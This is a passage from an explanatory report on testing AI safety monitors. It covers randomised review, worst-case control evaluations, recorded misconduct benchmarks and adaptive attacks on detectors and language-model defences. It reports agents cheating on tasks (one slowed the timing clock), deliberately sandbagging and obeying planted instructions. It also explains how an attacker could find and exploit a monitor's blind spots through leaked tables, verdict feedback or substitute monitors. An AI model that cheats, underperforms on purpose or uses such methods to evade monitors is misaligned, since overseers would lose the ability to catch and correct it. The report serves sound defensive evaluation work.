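|---|---|---|
| Reviewer concentrates on A | 10% | 70% |
| Reviewer concentrates on B | 70% | 10% |

If the reviewer always concentrates on A and the attacker knows this, the attacker uses B and the miss rate is 70%. If the reviewer instead tosses a fair coin for each transcript to choose between A and B, and keeps the result secret, the miss rate is ½ × 10% + ½ × 70% = 40% whichever type the attacker uses, even if the attacker knows about the coin. On a recorded set with equal numbers of A and B, the two policies would get the same score, because both would miss 40%.

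An even split is the best the reviewer can do here. If the reviewer concentrates on A with probability p, the miss rate is 0.7 − 0.6p for A and 0.1 + 0.6p for B. The attacker picks the type with the higher miss rate, so any p other than ½ lets more than 40% of attacks through. The best split changes if one type does more damage. Suppose an unflagged A does two units of damage and an unflagged B does one. The reviewer should then concentrate on A about 72% of the time, which holds the expected damage per attempt to 0.53 units for either type. With an even split, the attacker would use A and do 0.8 units of damage on average. To choose the best split, the reviewer therefore has to know something about the attacker's goal.

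The coin toss is the key in this game, and the reviewer has to replace it often. Suppose the reviewer tosses the coin only once a month, and an attack of type A goes unflagged. Such a miss is seven times as likely when the reviewer is concentrating on B as when the reviewer is concentrating on A, so the attacker can be 87.5% sure that the reviewer is concentrating on B. A second attack of type A in the same month would then go unflagged 62.5% of the time. If the reviewer tossed the coin again for each transcript, the figure would stay at 40%.

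### The worst-case assumption

*Control evaluations* test whether safety measures would hold if the AI system were trying to defeat them. The approach comes from *AI Control*, a December 2023 paper in which Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested safety measures against a model they assumed was working against its developer. Evaluators make the *worst-case assumption* that the attacker knows the defence and does the most harmful thing within its abilities. A *red team* of people or models puts this assumption into practice by playing the attacker.

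Evaluators assume the worst partly because nobody can sample the relevant attacks in advance. If a new agent meant to do harm but was waiting for a good moment, its transcripts until then would look like those of a harmless agent. Evaluators could guess how such an agent would behave and test the monitor against that, but they would have no data to check the guess against.

The other reason is that assuming the worst is safer than guessing what an attacker knows. An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so the best attack with full knowledge succeeds at least as often as the best attack with less. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) say that assuming perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic, but that it gives a lower bound on how well the classifier performs under attack. If a monitor does well enough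 under this assumption, the developer doesn't have to estimate what a real attacker would know.

Assuming the worst about the attacker gives an upper bound on the monitor's miss rate only if the evaluators find the best attack. They can compute that attack for a spam filter that adds up word weights. Nobody has a comparable method for a monitor that runs on a large language model, so the red team has to try whatever it can think of, and a cleverer attacker might achieve a higher miss rate. A control evaluation can therefore overestimate what the attacker knows while underestimating its skill. Evaluators also have to judge which attacks are within the agent's abilities, so some guesswork remains. Because models improve, a result for this year's agent is not an upper bound on the miss rate for next year's.

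### Is the assumption realistic?

A real agent may know nothing about the monitor. In the running example, the monitor misses 5% of attacks by an agent with no knowledge of it and 40% by an agent with full knowledge, so assuming full knowledge could make a useful monitor look bad. But an agent could learn about its monitor from its training data, because language models train on huge amounts of published text and developers and researchers publish descriptions of monitors and their weaknesses. An agent that works on its developer's own code might also find the monitor's instructions there. To learn that type 10 is the weak type, the agent would need more than a general description of monitoring, such as a published table of miss rates by type. The assumption of full knowledge is therefore most realistic where detailed results are available, and it becomes more realistic as models get better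 at using what they have read.

Partial knowledge can be nearly as useful to an attacker as full knowledge. Biggio and colleagues simulated two attackers trying to evade detectors of malicious PDF files. One knew everything about the detector. The other knew only its features and learning algorithm, and had 100 sample files with the detector's verdicts on them. The second attacker trained a substitute detector and designed attacks against it, which got past the real detector only slightly less often than the fully informed attacker's did. Results were similar when it used the files' true labels, so it could do without the verdicts. However, the sample files came from the same collection as the detector's training data, and the detectors worked only by counting about 100 keywords. The results make it risky to assume that ignorance of the details will stop an attacker, but the experiment didn't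 test how well a substitute would work against a monitor that reads whole transcripts.

Deployed agents' lack of practice is a better reason to doubt the assumption. A red team can try hundreds of attacks and see the verdict on each, while a deployed agent often starts every task with no memory of earlier ones. In the running example, seeing the verdicts on 20 independent candidates raised the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 64%. Real agents can get some practice, though. A blocking monitor gives feedback during a task, and agents that can write to shared files can leave notes for later runs. If the developer penalises flagged conduct during training, the training can also act as practice, because it discourages only the conduct that the monitor catches.

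Developers know whether their own agents see the monitor's verdicts and whether the monitor was used in training, and they can count how often an agent retries a blocked action. A developer who can show that agents get at most three verdicts per task can reasonably test with three tries instead of hundreds. Biggio and colleagues recommend repeating a security test with different levels of attacker knowledge and capability where necessary. A full-knowledge result and a no-feedback result are more useful together than either is alone, because the gap between them shows how much the outcome depends on assumptions about the attacker.

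An agent may also cause harm without trying to evade detection, for example by mistakenly deleting files that someone needs. The worst-case assumption is the wrong model for such harm, and preparing only for the worst case can make a monitor worse at catching it. Suppose that 90% of unintended harm in the reviewer game is of type A. A reviewer who always concentrates on A catches 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of it, while one who tosses a coin catches 60%. Against an attacker who knows the policy, the first reviewer catches 30% and the second still catches 60%.

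Which policy catches more overall depends on the share of harmful transcripts that come from such attackers. If that share is s, always concentrating on A catches 84% − 54% × s of all harmful transcripts, which is more than 60% as long as s is below about 44%. A developer who thinks deliberate attacks are rare could reasonably choose this policy, unless those attacks would do much more damage. With the bound, a developer doesn't need to estimate what the attackers know, but still needs to estimate how common and how serious deliberate attacks are.

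### What secrecy buys and how developers lose it

Keeping a monitor's details secret does help. An attacker who doesn't know the monitor's weak types has to risk being flagged to find them. Secrecy also gains time, because attackers need to study the monitor before they can exploit it. In the reviewer game, keeping the coin toss secret reduces the miss rate from 70% to 40%. If the attacker learns the result in a share q of cases, the miss rate is 40% + 30% × q, so a leak in a third of cases raises it to 50%.

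An attacker can learn a monitor's secrets through staff, stolen files and publications, but may also work them out from the monitor's verdicts. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek criticised earlier work for assuming that attackers know the classifier perfectly. They devised efficient methods for learning enough about a simple classifier to attack it, and showed that these worked on real spam data. An attacker who can get a monitor's verdicts may therefore not need perfect knowledge of the monitor to attack it.

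A developer may not notice that the secret has leaked. Kerckhoffs warned that once an enemy has deciphered one message, they can instantly read every later message in the same key. Similarly, an attacker who has found an attack that the monitor reliably misses can repeat it until the developer changes the monitor, and an unflagged attack gives the developer no reason to do so. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a breakable cipher was good enough because the army could change the key. He agreed that changing the key must be possible, but thought it was a mistake to rely on this during a long campaign. Developers are similarly relying on a later change when they tolerate a known blind spot because they could rewrite the monitor's instructions.

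Secrecy also makes it harder for others to find mistakes. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to adopt only a method that its schools could teach openly, partly because officers who had learned to break ciphers would avoid blunders when using them. Openness about a monitor carries a risk that he didn't face with a sound cipher. A table of miss rates by attack type helps outside experts judge the monitor, but an attacker can also use it to choose the type most likely to succeed. Developers can limit this risk by showing the table to outside reviewers in confidence.

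Developers can also measure how much they depend on a secret by giving it to one red team and withholding it from another of similar skill. If the monitor misses 40% of attacks from the team with the secret and 5% from the team without it, the developer should plan for a 40% miss rate once attackers learn the secret.

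## Benchmark studies that score monitors on recorded transcripts

A monitor's score depends on how the recorded attacks were produced, and four recorded sets published between October 2025 and October 2026 use very different sources. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, combines misconduct that METR found in its own test runs with misconduct that it asked for. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs bad and good responses to the same kinds of request. Caldwell and colleagues recorded agents on security-testing jobs, and Pramod and colleagues had a language model write most of their transcripts.

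| | Size | Source of the harmful conduct | Labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 10,919 transcripts | About 170 observed cases, 1,505 prompted | Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 | Best monitors detect 87% of cheating and 78% of deliberate underperformance at 5% false positives |
| Yang and colleagues | 3,010 responses | Older datasets, or misleading cues | Automatic checks, with two reviewers for one category | Miss rates from under 10% to about 70% across 22 models |
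| Caldwell and colleagues | 4,897 actions in 100 transcripts | Tasks that tempt agents to break the rules | Five penetration testers | Best monitor has an F1 of 0.66, against 0.78 for the experts |
| Pramod and colleagues | About 6,200 transcripts | Written by a language model | Fixed rules and language models | AUC of 0.95 and 0.99 on two kinds of attack |

The results in the last column can't be ranked against each other, because they use different measures and different false positive rates.

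### Observed, tempted, prompted or written

Observed misconduct is the closest to what a monitor has to catch in use. METR searched its existing runs and found 103 in which an agent got around the rules of its task without being told to, for example by handing in an existing model instead of training one. With about 100 cases, the 95% interval for a detection rate of 87% runs from roughly 79% to 92%. METR found the runs by looking for suspiciously high scores and words such as "cheating" and "hack", and by using some automated classification. Cheating that left none of these signs is less likely to be in the set, and a monitor is probably worse at catching it, so 87% is likely too high for cheating in general.

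Real use provides far more transcripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts from a public collection of coding sessions. Because these sessions were real work, the agents had no test to recognise. Calculating a miss rate from such data would also require reading a sample of the transcripts that no monitor flagged.

Caldwell and colleagues used 30 tasks in which the most direct route to the goal violates a restriction set by the user, such as not touching a particular machine. The researchers chose the temptations, but nobody told the agents to give in to them. The agents violated a restriction in 7.7% of their actions, and the researchers kept that rate instead of adding more violations. The agents weren't trying to fool a monitor, and the researchers state that they didn't measure how well the monitors would resist manipulation.

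Some behavior is so rare that evaluators have to prompt models to produce it. METR looked for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, and found no severe case in its existing runs. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse some of them or give up early. METR says the sandbagging is obvious in many of the resulting transcripts and thinks models could hide it much better, so the 78% detection rate may be higher than it would be for real sandbagging. Some real sandbagging might be undetectable from a transcript because it would look like the work of a weaker model.

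Yang and colleagues used misleading cues instead of instructions. In one category, the cue suggested a wrong answer, for example by saying that a colleague was sure of it. They kept the response only if the model had answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it. In another category, the request contained a loophole, and they kept the response only if two reviewers agreed that the model had exploited it. These filters make the labels more reliable, but they do so by removing the doubtful cases, which would be hardest for a monitor to classify.

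Written transcripts are the easiest to produce and can show behavior that nobody has observed. Pramod and colleagues estimate that generating their whole set would take 8 to 11 hours on a single processor. But one small model, Gemma 4, wrote all of it, so the set is much less varied than its size suggests.

### Artefacts of how transcripts were made

An *artefact* is a trace of how a transcript was made that wouldn't appear in real conduct. METR's agents often mentioned in their reasoning that they were "supposed to" sabotage the task, so a monitor could have caught them by noticing the instruction. METR had another model rewrite such phrases as the agent's own intention, and ran every transcript's reasoning through the same procedure so that signs of editing wouldn't identify the harmful ones. METR checked a hundred edits and found none wrong, but by the rule of three, up to about 3% of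 all the edits could still be wrong. In the edited transcripts, the agents still say in their reasoning that they want to sabotage the task, which a real saboteur might not do.

Artefacts can also make misconduct harder to catch. Part of Pramod and colleagues' set depicts agents that obey instructions planted in a web page or email. They told the model writing these transcripts never to mention the planted task after completing it. A real agent that had been deceived might well report what it had done, giving the monitor an easy clue.

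A monitor's score also depends on the harmless transcripts in the test set. In the part of the set that tests planted instructions, the harmless transcripts contain planted instructions too, but the agent refuses to follow them. A monitor that judged the whole conversation had an AUC of only 0.52 on this part, barely better than guessing. The same monitor had an AUC of 0.96 on attacks in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The harmless transcripts for those attacks were ordinary tasks, so a monitor could do well by noticing that the subject matter sounded harmful. When the researchers told the monitor to judge only the agent's latest action, its AUC was 0.95 on split requests and 0.985 on planted instructions.

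A further test used copies of harmful transcripts that were changed at the first harmful step so that the agent refused to take it. With most underlying models, monitors told to judge the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, at thresholds meant to flag no more than 10% of harmless transcripts. This shows that the monitors respond partly to the topic. Some of these flags could still be useful, since some developers would want to know about a user who makes such requests.

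Evaluators can limit artefacts by making the harmless transcripts the same way as the harmful ones. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* describes 550 harmless runs by the same model that had produced an existing set of attacks. The runs cover the same 116 tasks, and each task is equally common among the harmless runs and the attacks, so a monitor can't score well just by recognising the model or the task.

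A second check is to remove a suspected clue and score the monitor again. Pramod and colleagues had shown the writing model the attacker's overall goal, which might have made the agent's messages sound guilty. They rewrote 50 harmful transcripts without it, and the monitor they tested flagged 40 of the rewritten versions, compared with 42 of the originals. The monitor therefore probably didn't depend on that clue, but the researchers acknowledge that there may be others.

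### When the labellers disagree

The penetration testers' unanimous agreement on 88.1% of actions sounds high, but most actions are plainly harmless and easy to agree on. Researchers correct for this with *kappa*,

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is how often two labellers agree and C is how often they would agree by chance. If two people each called a random 7.7% of actions violations, they would agree on 0.923² + 0.077², or about 86%, of all actions. Caldwell and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.64, which corresponds to an average pair of experts agreeing on about 95%. The experts disagreed on about 580 actions, while the majority found only about 380 violations. When the researchers scored each expert against the majority of the others, the average F1 was 0.78, so the best monitor's 0.66 is closer to expert performance than it looks.

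Language models are cheaper labellers, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Pramod and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to mark the first harmful step in each transcript with split requests. A second copy of Opus 5 chose the same message in 37 of 40 transcripts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, did so in 27. Opus 5 also found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 transcripts that were supposed to be harmful.

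These labels affect one of the study's main results. The best monitor raised its first flag between the first harmful step and the completion of the attack in only 50% of transcripts with split requests. Nearly all of the other flags came before the first harmful step. The researchers examined 21 of these early flags and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent hadn't yet sent. Their labelling rules don't count drafting as harm, but a developer who wants to stop the agent at that point would give the same monitor a much better score.

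Wrong labels also limit which differences between monitors a test set can measure. Suppose that 6 of the 200 attacks in the running example are actually harmless. A perfect monitor would then score 97%, and a monitor that scored 99% would be worse because it must have flagged some of the harmless transcripts.

### Very low false positive rates

Developers who monitor a lot of traffic need false positive rates well below the 5% or 10% used in these studies. METR chose 5% because its staff could check that many flags during an evaluation, and it notes that monitors still have much room for improvement where very few false positives are acceptable. Measuring performance at a 0.1% false positive rate is difficult for three reasons.

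One problem is the shortage of harmless transcripts. METR reviewed 1,014, but would need about 10,000 to set a threshold that ten harmless transcripts would exceed as false alarms.

Adding unreviewed transcripts to a benchmark can lead evaluators to set a monitor's threshold too high. METR has 8,229 unreviewed transcripts that it presumes harmless, but it estimates that 6% of them, or about 490, are mislabelled. A threshold that flags 1% of the 8,229 allows 82 flags. A perfect monitor would give the 490 mislabelled transcripts the highest scores, so all 82 flags would be correct and the threshold would be much too high. METR avoided this by scoring monitors only on reviewed transcripts.

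Finally, the monitor's scores may be too coarse. Pramod and colleagues point out that if 3% of harmless transcripts get the maximum score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 3% of them. Most of their main monitors could not reach a false positive rate of 2% in most random splits of the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each transcript a single whole number from 1 to 10, so there was no usable threshold between 9 and 10. At 9 it flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, while at 10 it flagged none of them and caught 55% of the harmful ones.

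Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed extrapolating from false positive rates that evaluators can measure, in a post on "logit ROCs". The logit of a rate x is ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. If D is the detection rate and F the false positive rate, evaluators fit a straight line,

logit(D) = a + b × logit(F)

and read off D at a lower F. The line is exact if the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts both follow a logistic distribution, a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. The share of scores above a threshold t then has a logit that falls in a straight line as t rises. This is true of both D and F, so each is also a straight line when plotted against the other.

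Suppose the monitor in the running example detects 98% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and 95% at 1%. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.57 and predicts a detection rate of 83% at 0.1%. This estimate is more useful than assuming the rate stays at 95%, but it is sensitive to small errors in the measured points. If the detection rate at 1% were 92%, the prediction would drop to 60%, and if it were 97%, the prediction would be 95%. Detection rates of 92%, 95% and 97% are all inside the 95% interval for 190 detections out of 200. More points would make the line less sensitive to these errors, but they come from the same transcripts, so their errors are correlated.

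The method also assumes that the pattern continues where there are no data. A rare kind of harmless work that looks very suspicious, such as an authorised security test, might make up 0.2% of traffic and be missing from the recorded set. The line would then overstate the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would also give a detection rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 at a false positive rate of 1%, although no threshold gives that monitor this rate. Extrapolation is therefore good for choosing which monitors to put through a larger test, but it can't replace that test before deployment.

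### Long transcripts

Martin and Roger (2026) found in *Classifier Context Rot* that monitors do worse on long transcripts, so testing them only on short recorded ones does not reveal this weakness. Most texts in AutoMonitor-Bench are between tens and several thousand tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). In the set by Pramod and colleagues, the main transcripts with split requests average about 30 messages. An agent that works for hours can produce much longer transcripts.

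Even if a test set includes some long transcripts, its average detection rate can hide a monitor's weakness on them, just as it can hide a weakness on one type of attack. If a monitor detects 97% of attacks in short transcripts and 77% in long ones, and 10% of the recorded attacks are in long transcripts, the overall rate is still 95%.

Developers can cut transcripts into pieces and have the monitor read them separately. METR does this and repeats the first five messages in every piece to show the monitor what the task was. But splitting a transcript may separate two actions that are suspicious only together. More pieces also mean more chances of a false alarm, as with monitors that judge each action separately.

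Showing the monitor less can help, but the effect depends on the model. When Caldwell and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the user's request and the proposed action, it caught 81% of violations, compared with 44% when it had the full history. GLM-5.2, the best monitor in the study, did better with the full history, improving from 79% to 86%. These figures don't isolate the effect of length, because the monitors gave yes/no answers and their false positive rates also changed. Sonnet's fell from about 9% to under 3% with the full history, so it caught fewer violations partly because it flagged less often overall. A better test would place the same harmful actions in harmless transcripts of different lengths and compare detection at a fixed false positive rate.

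### Tuning a monitor to its test set

Developers improve a monitor by looking at its mistakes, changing its instructions and scoring it again. If they keep using the same set of recorded transcripts, the monitor may end up working better on that set than on other transcripts.

Suppose developers write 20 versions of a monitor's instructions, each of which would detect 95% of new attacks. If the versions' misses on 200 recorded attacks are independent, the best version will score 97.6% on average. Developers who pick that version and report its score will think they have halved the miss rate, although it will still miss 5% of new attacks. In practice, versions of one monitor tend to miss the same attacks, which makes the exaggeration smaller. But it can be larger if developers read the transcripts the monitor missed and write instructions to catch those attacks.

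Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *The reusable holdout* that reusing a test set can inflate a classifier's score. They generated data with random labels, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new cases. They repeatedly used a test set to choose which features to include, and the resulting classifier appeared to be about 63% accurate on that set. Their remedy puts a program between the analysts and the test set. For each question the analysts ask, the program compares the result on the training data with the result on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If not, it returns the test result with random noise added. In the same experiment, this kept the reported accuracy close to 50%. The method needs large test sets because the noise has to be small compared with the differences that developers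 care about. With 200 attacks, it is simpler to set half aside and use them only for the final score.

The best evidence from practice is more reassuring about reusing test sets. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test sets for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two of these sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the classifiers had become fitted to the old images, the newest ones should have gained less on the new images than on the old. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

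This result only partly carries over to monitors. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so luck affects its scores much less than it affects scores on a set of a few hundred attacks. The drop in accuracy is a reason for caution because it occurred without an attacker. Researchers tried to reproduce the same source of data, yet the same classifiers scored more than ten points lower on the new test.

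Training a monitor on one kind of misbehavior can make it miss more of another kind, and testing it only on new examples of the first kind won't reveal this. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate on new examples of insecure code fell from 59% to 0%, but its miss rate on code that exploited loopholes in the task rose from 49% to 86%. When they repeated this with a larger model, its false positive rate in the loophole category also fell from 47% to 1%, so it had nearly stopped flagging anything there. The smaller model still missed 70% of the code that exploited loopholes after training on 153,581 examples from all categories together.

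### What recorded sets do well

Recorded sets are very good for comparing monitors, because every monitor reads the same transcripts. Suppose monitor A misses 10 of 200 attacks and monitor B misses 18. If the monitors were equally good and were tested on separate sets of 200, a difference this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. When both are tested on the same set, evaluators can ignore the attacks that both catch or both miss. If both miss the same 8 attacks, A alone misses 2 and B alone misses 10. Equally good monitors would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time, so the shared set gives stronger evidence with 200 attacks instead of 400. The ranking applies to attacks like those in the set and could be different for others.

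Developers can also rerun the set after every change to a monitor and see what got worse. When Yang and colleagues required Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence for its verdicts, its miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false positive rate rose from 36% to 58%. They could detect that rise only because half of the set was harmless.

Recorded sets are an easy way to find candidate blind spots. Caldwell and colleagues showed eight monitors a general policy and the proposed action, but not the user's request. Half of the monitors caught no more than about 0.5% of violations, because the limits of each job were in the request. Reading individual misses can be just as informative. In one of METR's transcripts, an agent that had to speed up a program instead slowed down the clock that timed it. The monitor gave this a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, and its explanation specifically ruled out tampering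 with timers. A developer can use that explanation to decide which attacks to write next.

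## Experiments in which attackers respond to the detector

A recorded set helps developers find attacks that a monitor misses, but the attackers who produced it could not adapt to the finished monitor. To measure how much that matters, researchers test a defence on existing attacks, then test it again with attackers who know how it works. They keep the defence, its threshold and the tasks the same, so the difference between the two scores comes from the attackers.

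The new attackers may do better because they know the defence, or just because they use stronger methods. Researchers can separate these effects by adding a test in which equally strong attackers don't know that the defence exists. If D is the detection rate, then

D(old) − D(informed) = [ D(old) − D(unaware) ] + [ D(unaware) − D(informed) ]

The first bracket is the effect of stronger methods, and the second is the effect of knowing the defence. The longest record of such experiments comes from image classification.

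### Ten detectors of altered images

An adversarial example is an input, such as an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Early attempts to get classifiers to label such images correctly mostly failed, so some researchers built detectors to reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They used an attacker who didn't know about the detector, one who knew its design but had no access to the trained detector, and one who knew everything about it.

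Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers reported, because the designers tested them on weaker attacks. The fully informed attacker got past all ten. Carlini and Wagner measured the remaining protection by how much more the attacker had to alter an image when the detector was in place. By this measure, five detectors gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

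One detector, a network trained to treat altered images as a separate class, caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's altered digits. The fully informed attacker got past it every time, with alterations only 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. The attacker without access to the trained detector built a substitute from different data, and attacks designed against the substitute got past the real detector 98% of the time. Keeping the detector's details secret would therefore have helped very little.

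The best detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and rejected images on which the results varied too much. On digits, it caught 96% of attacks made with older methods, 75% of those from the strong but unaware attacker, and about 2% of those from the informed attacker. Stronger methods therefore account for 21 points of the drop, and knowledge of the detector for 73. But the informed attacker also had to alter the images much more, and on digits the changes were close to visible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they hadn't completely broken.

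Some detectors had learned to recognise how existing attacks were made, much as a monitor can learn to recognise artefacts in synthetic transcripts. The digit images in the standard collection have blank borders, and the usual attacks left faint marks there. One detector relied on these marks, which an attacker can avoid by leaving the border unchanged. The detector found no such difference in colour photographs.

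One weakness of these results is that Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the code hadn't been released. They found one very difficult to train, and their version may have been worse than the original. The risk of a flawed rebuild matters less for the detectors that did well in these tests until the attacker learned about them.

### Later rounds and the defences that held

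Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference. The nine came from every accepted paper that argued for security against an attacker with full access, except two that offered mathematical proofs. They got past six of the defences completely and a seventh partly. The table gives the defended classifier's accuracy under attack where the designers' figure is directly comparable.

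| Defence | Designers' figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding pixel values in coarse steps | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with training on attacks | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image closer to typical images | 46% | 9% |

The designers used different sets of images and allowed different amounts of alteration, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Athalye and colleagues attacked the random resizing defence with a stronger method that its designers had considered but dismissed as computationally impossible.

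Seven of the nine defences had looked strong because they broke a calculation that the usual attack relies on, either deliberately or by accident. The attack calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's error, then changes the pixels to increase that error. When the calculation failed, the attack got stuck, but images that would fool the classifier still existed. The attackers found them after repairing or replacing the calculation.

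Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove the claims made for two of the defences, both of which used *adversarial training*. During training, the developer creates attacks against the classifier and teaches it to label them correctly. The original version repeats this as the classifier changes, reducing the error under the worst alteration that the attack can find. This roughly solves the defender's problem in a Stackelberg game.

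The classifiers still weren't secure. An ordinary classifier labels about 95% of unaltered photographs correctly, but the better of these labelled only 47% of attacked ones correctly. It also offered limited protection against kinds of alteration that its training hadn't included. Its designers' claims held because they had tested it against a strong attack and claimed no more than the results supported. Training on a weak attack can do harm. The classifier in the table that fell from 80% to 30% would have done better with the original adversarial training alone.

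By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defences they selected. Most were no better than an undefended classifier. One detector's designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks that kept their changes to the image within a set limit. A new attack cut this to 17%, and an improved version cut it to 0%, so the detector flagged these attacks less often than ordinary images. Another classifier's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

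It therefore isn't enough for developers to report that they used adaptive attacks. Designers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but no single approach worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to adapt attacks to each defence by hand. All the designers who replied to them accepted that the new attacks worked.

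### The same pattern in language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to keep users from getting harmful answers, and others to keep a model from obeying instructions planted in text it reads. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The paper's new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

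For two of the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues measured the success rates of both fixed and adaptive attacks themselves, on a benchmark of agent tasks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. This comparison is cleaner than one between a designer's published figure and someone else's later result, because nobody had to reconstruct the defence or the tasks. The fixed attacks had become a poor test partly because such collections are made up of prompts that worked against earlier models.

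The results are most useful for showing which claims about the defences failed. Nasr and colleagues caution that the figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences, because they kept each designer's test setup where they could. They also gave the attackers a lot of computing power and held a contest with more than 500 participants, aiming to find out whether a defence could be beaten without trying to measure how difficult that was.

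Griffin and colleagues measured results from under 1% to 23% for one monitor of AI agents, depending on both how they produced the attacks and how much effort they put into them.

### What makes an adaptive test informative

If a measured miss rate depends this much on the attackers, readers need to know what the attackers could do and how hard they tried. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out conditions for testing image classifiers, most of which also apply to monitors.

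Developers first have to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability precisely enough that a test could prove their claim about the monitor wrong. For example, they might claim that a monitor flags at least 80% of attempts to copy confidential code, at a false positive rate of 1%, when the agent knows the monitor's instructions but never sees a verdict. A red team would refute this claim by getting 50% of such attempts past the monitor. If the red team switched the monitor off instead, it would have found a serious problem but wouldn't have refuted the claim.

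The test report should also state whether the red team saw scores or only flags, how many verdicts it got, and how many hours and how much computing it used. Carlini and colleagues oppose tight limits on computing, since few real attackers could run 100 steps of a calculation but not 1,000. Limits on the number of verdicts make more sense for monitors, since a deployed agent may see only a few.

#### Plotting results against effort

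A single miss rate doesn't show whether the attackers had run out of ideas or were still improving. Suppose that a red team attacks the monitor in the running example and gets these results:

| Verdicts allowed per attack | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 80 | 34% |

If the team had stopped at ten verdicts, it would have reported a miss rate of 12%, but doubling the number of verdicts to 20 nearly doubles that rate. Doubling from 40 to 80 adds only one percentage point. Carlini and colleagues recommend this doubling test to check whether an attack has reached its limit. The miss rate has levelled off for this attack, but another method might still raise it.

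The same measurements can reveal a faulty attack. More effort or knowledge shouldn't make attackers less successful, so if a team that has the monitor's instructions does clearly worse than an equally skilled team without them, the better-informed team has probably missed a stronger attack. Evaluators can also let the attackers remove all the harm from their transcripts. The monitor should then classify nearly all of them as harmless, and if it doesn't, the evaluators need to find out what in the transcripts is causing the flags.

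Averages over whole methods can hide how much an attacker could achieve by combining them. Let m(a, x) be 1 if the monitor misses attack method a on task x, and 0 if it flags it. The miss rate of the best single method is

max over a of ( average over x of m(a, x) )

while the miss rate for an attacker who uses the best method on each task is

average over x of ( max over a of m(a, x) )

Suppose three methods each get past the monitor on 10 out of 100 tasks, and these tasks don't overlap. The monitor's miss rate is 10% against any one method, but 30% against an attacker who picks the right method for each task. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the second figure. For monitors, that figure applies only if the attacker can tell which method will work on which task, so evaluators should report both.

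Random variation in the monitor's answers can inflate the second figure, because an attack may go unflagged once by luck. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier that mislabelled 5% to 10% of even unaltered images when they submitted the same image repeatedly. An attacker could beat it by resubmitting one image until the classifier made a mistake. If a real attacker could keep resubmitting a transcript to the monitor, evaluators should count these lucky misses. Otherwise, they should score the chosen attacks again and use only the new scores.

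#### A held-out monitor

When a red team develops attacks using a monitor's verdicts, the attacks may exploit quirks of that monitor. The resulting miss rate applies to an attacker who can get the same feedback. To learn what an attacker without this feedback could do, evaluators let the red team practise on substitute monitors and use the real one, called the *held-out monitor*, only for the final test.

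A held-out monitor may have a low miss rate only because the substitutes were too different from it. Carlini and colleagues advise making a substitute as similar to the real defence as possible. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks developed on a substitute image classifier typically succeed less than half the time on the real one, even when direct attacks on the real one almost always succeed. A high miss rate is therefore more informative than a low one. It shows that attackers can find a monitor's weaknesses without seeing any of its verdicts.

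#### Attacks that still do the harm

Red teams that get credit for every unflagged transcript may produce attacks that no longer achieve anything. To check an agent's attack, evaluators can run it in an isolated copy of the system and see what happens. If the red team has only edited a transcript, evaluators have to judge whether the edited commands would have worked.

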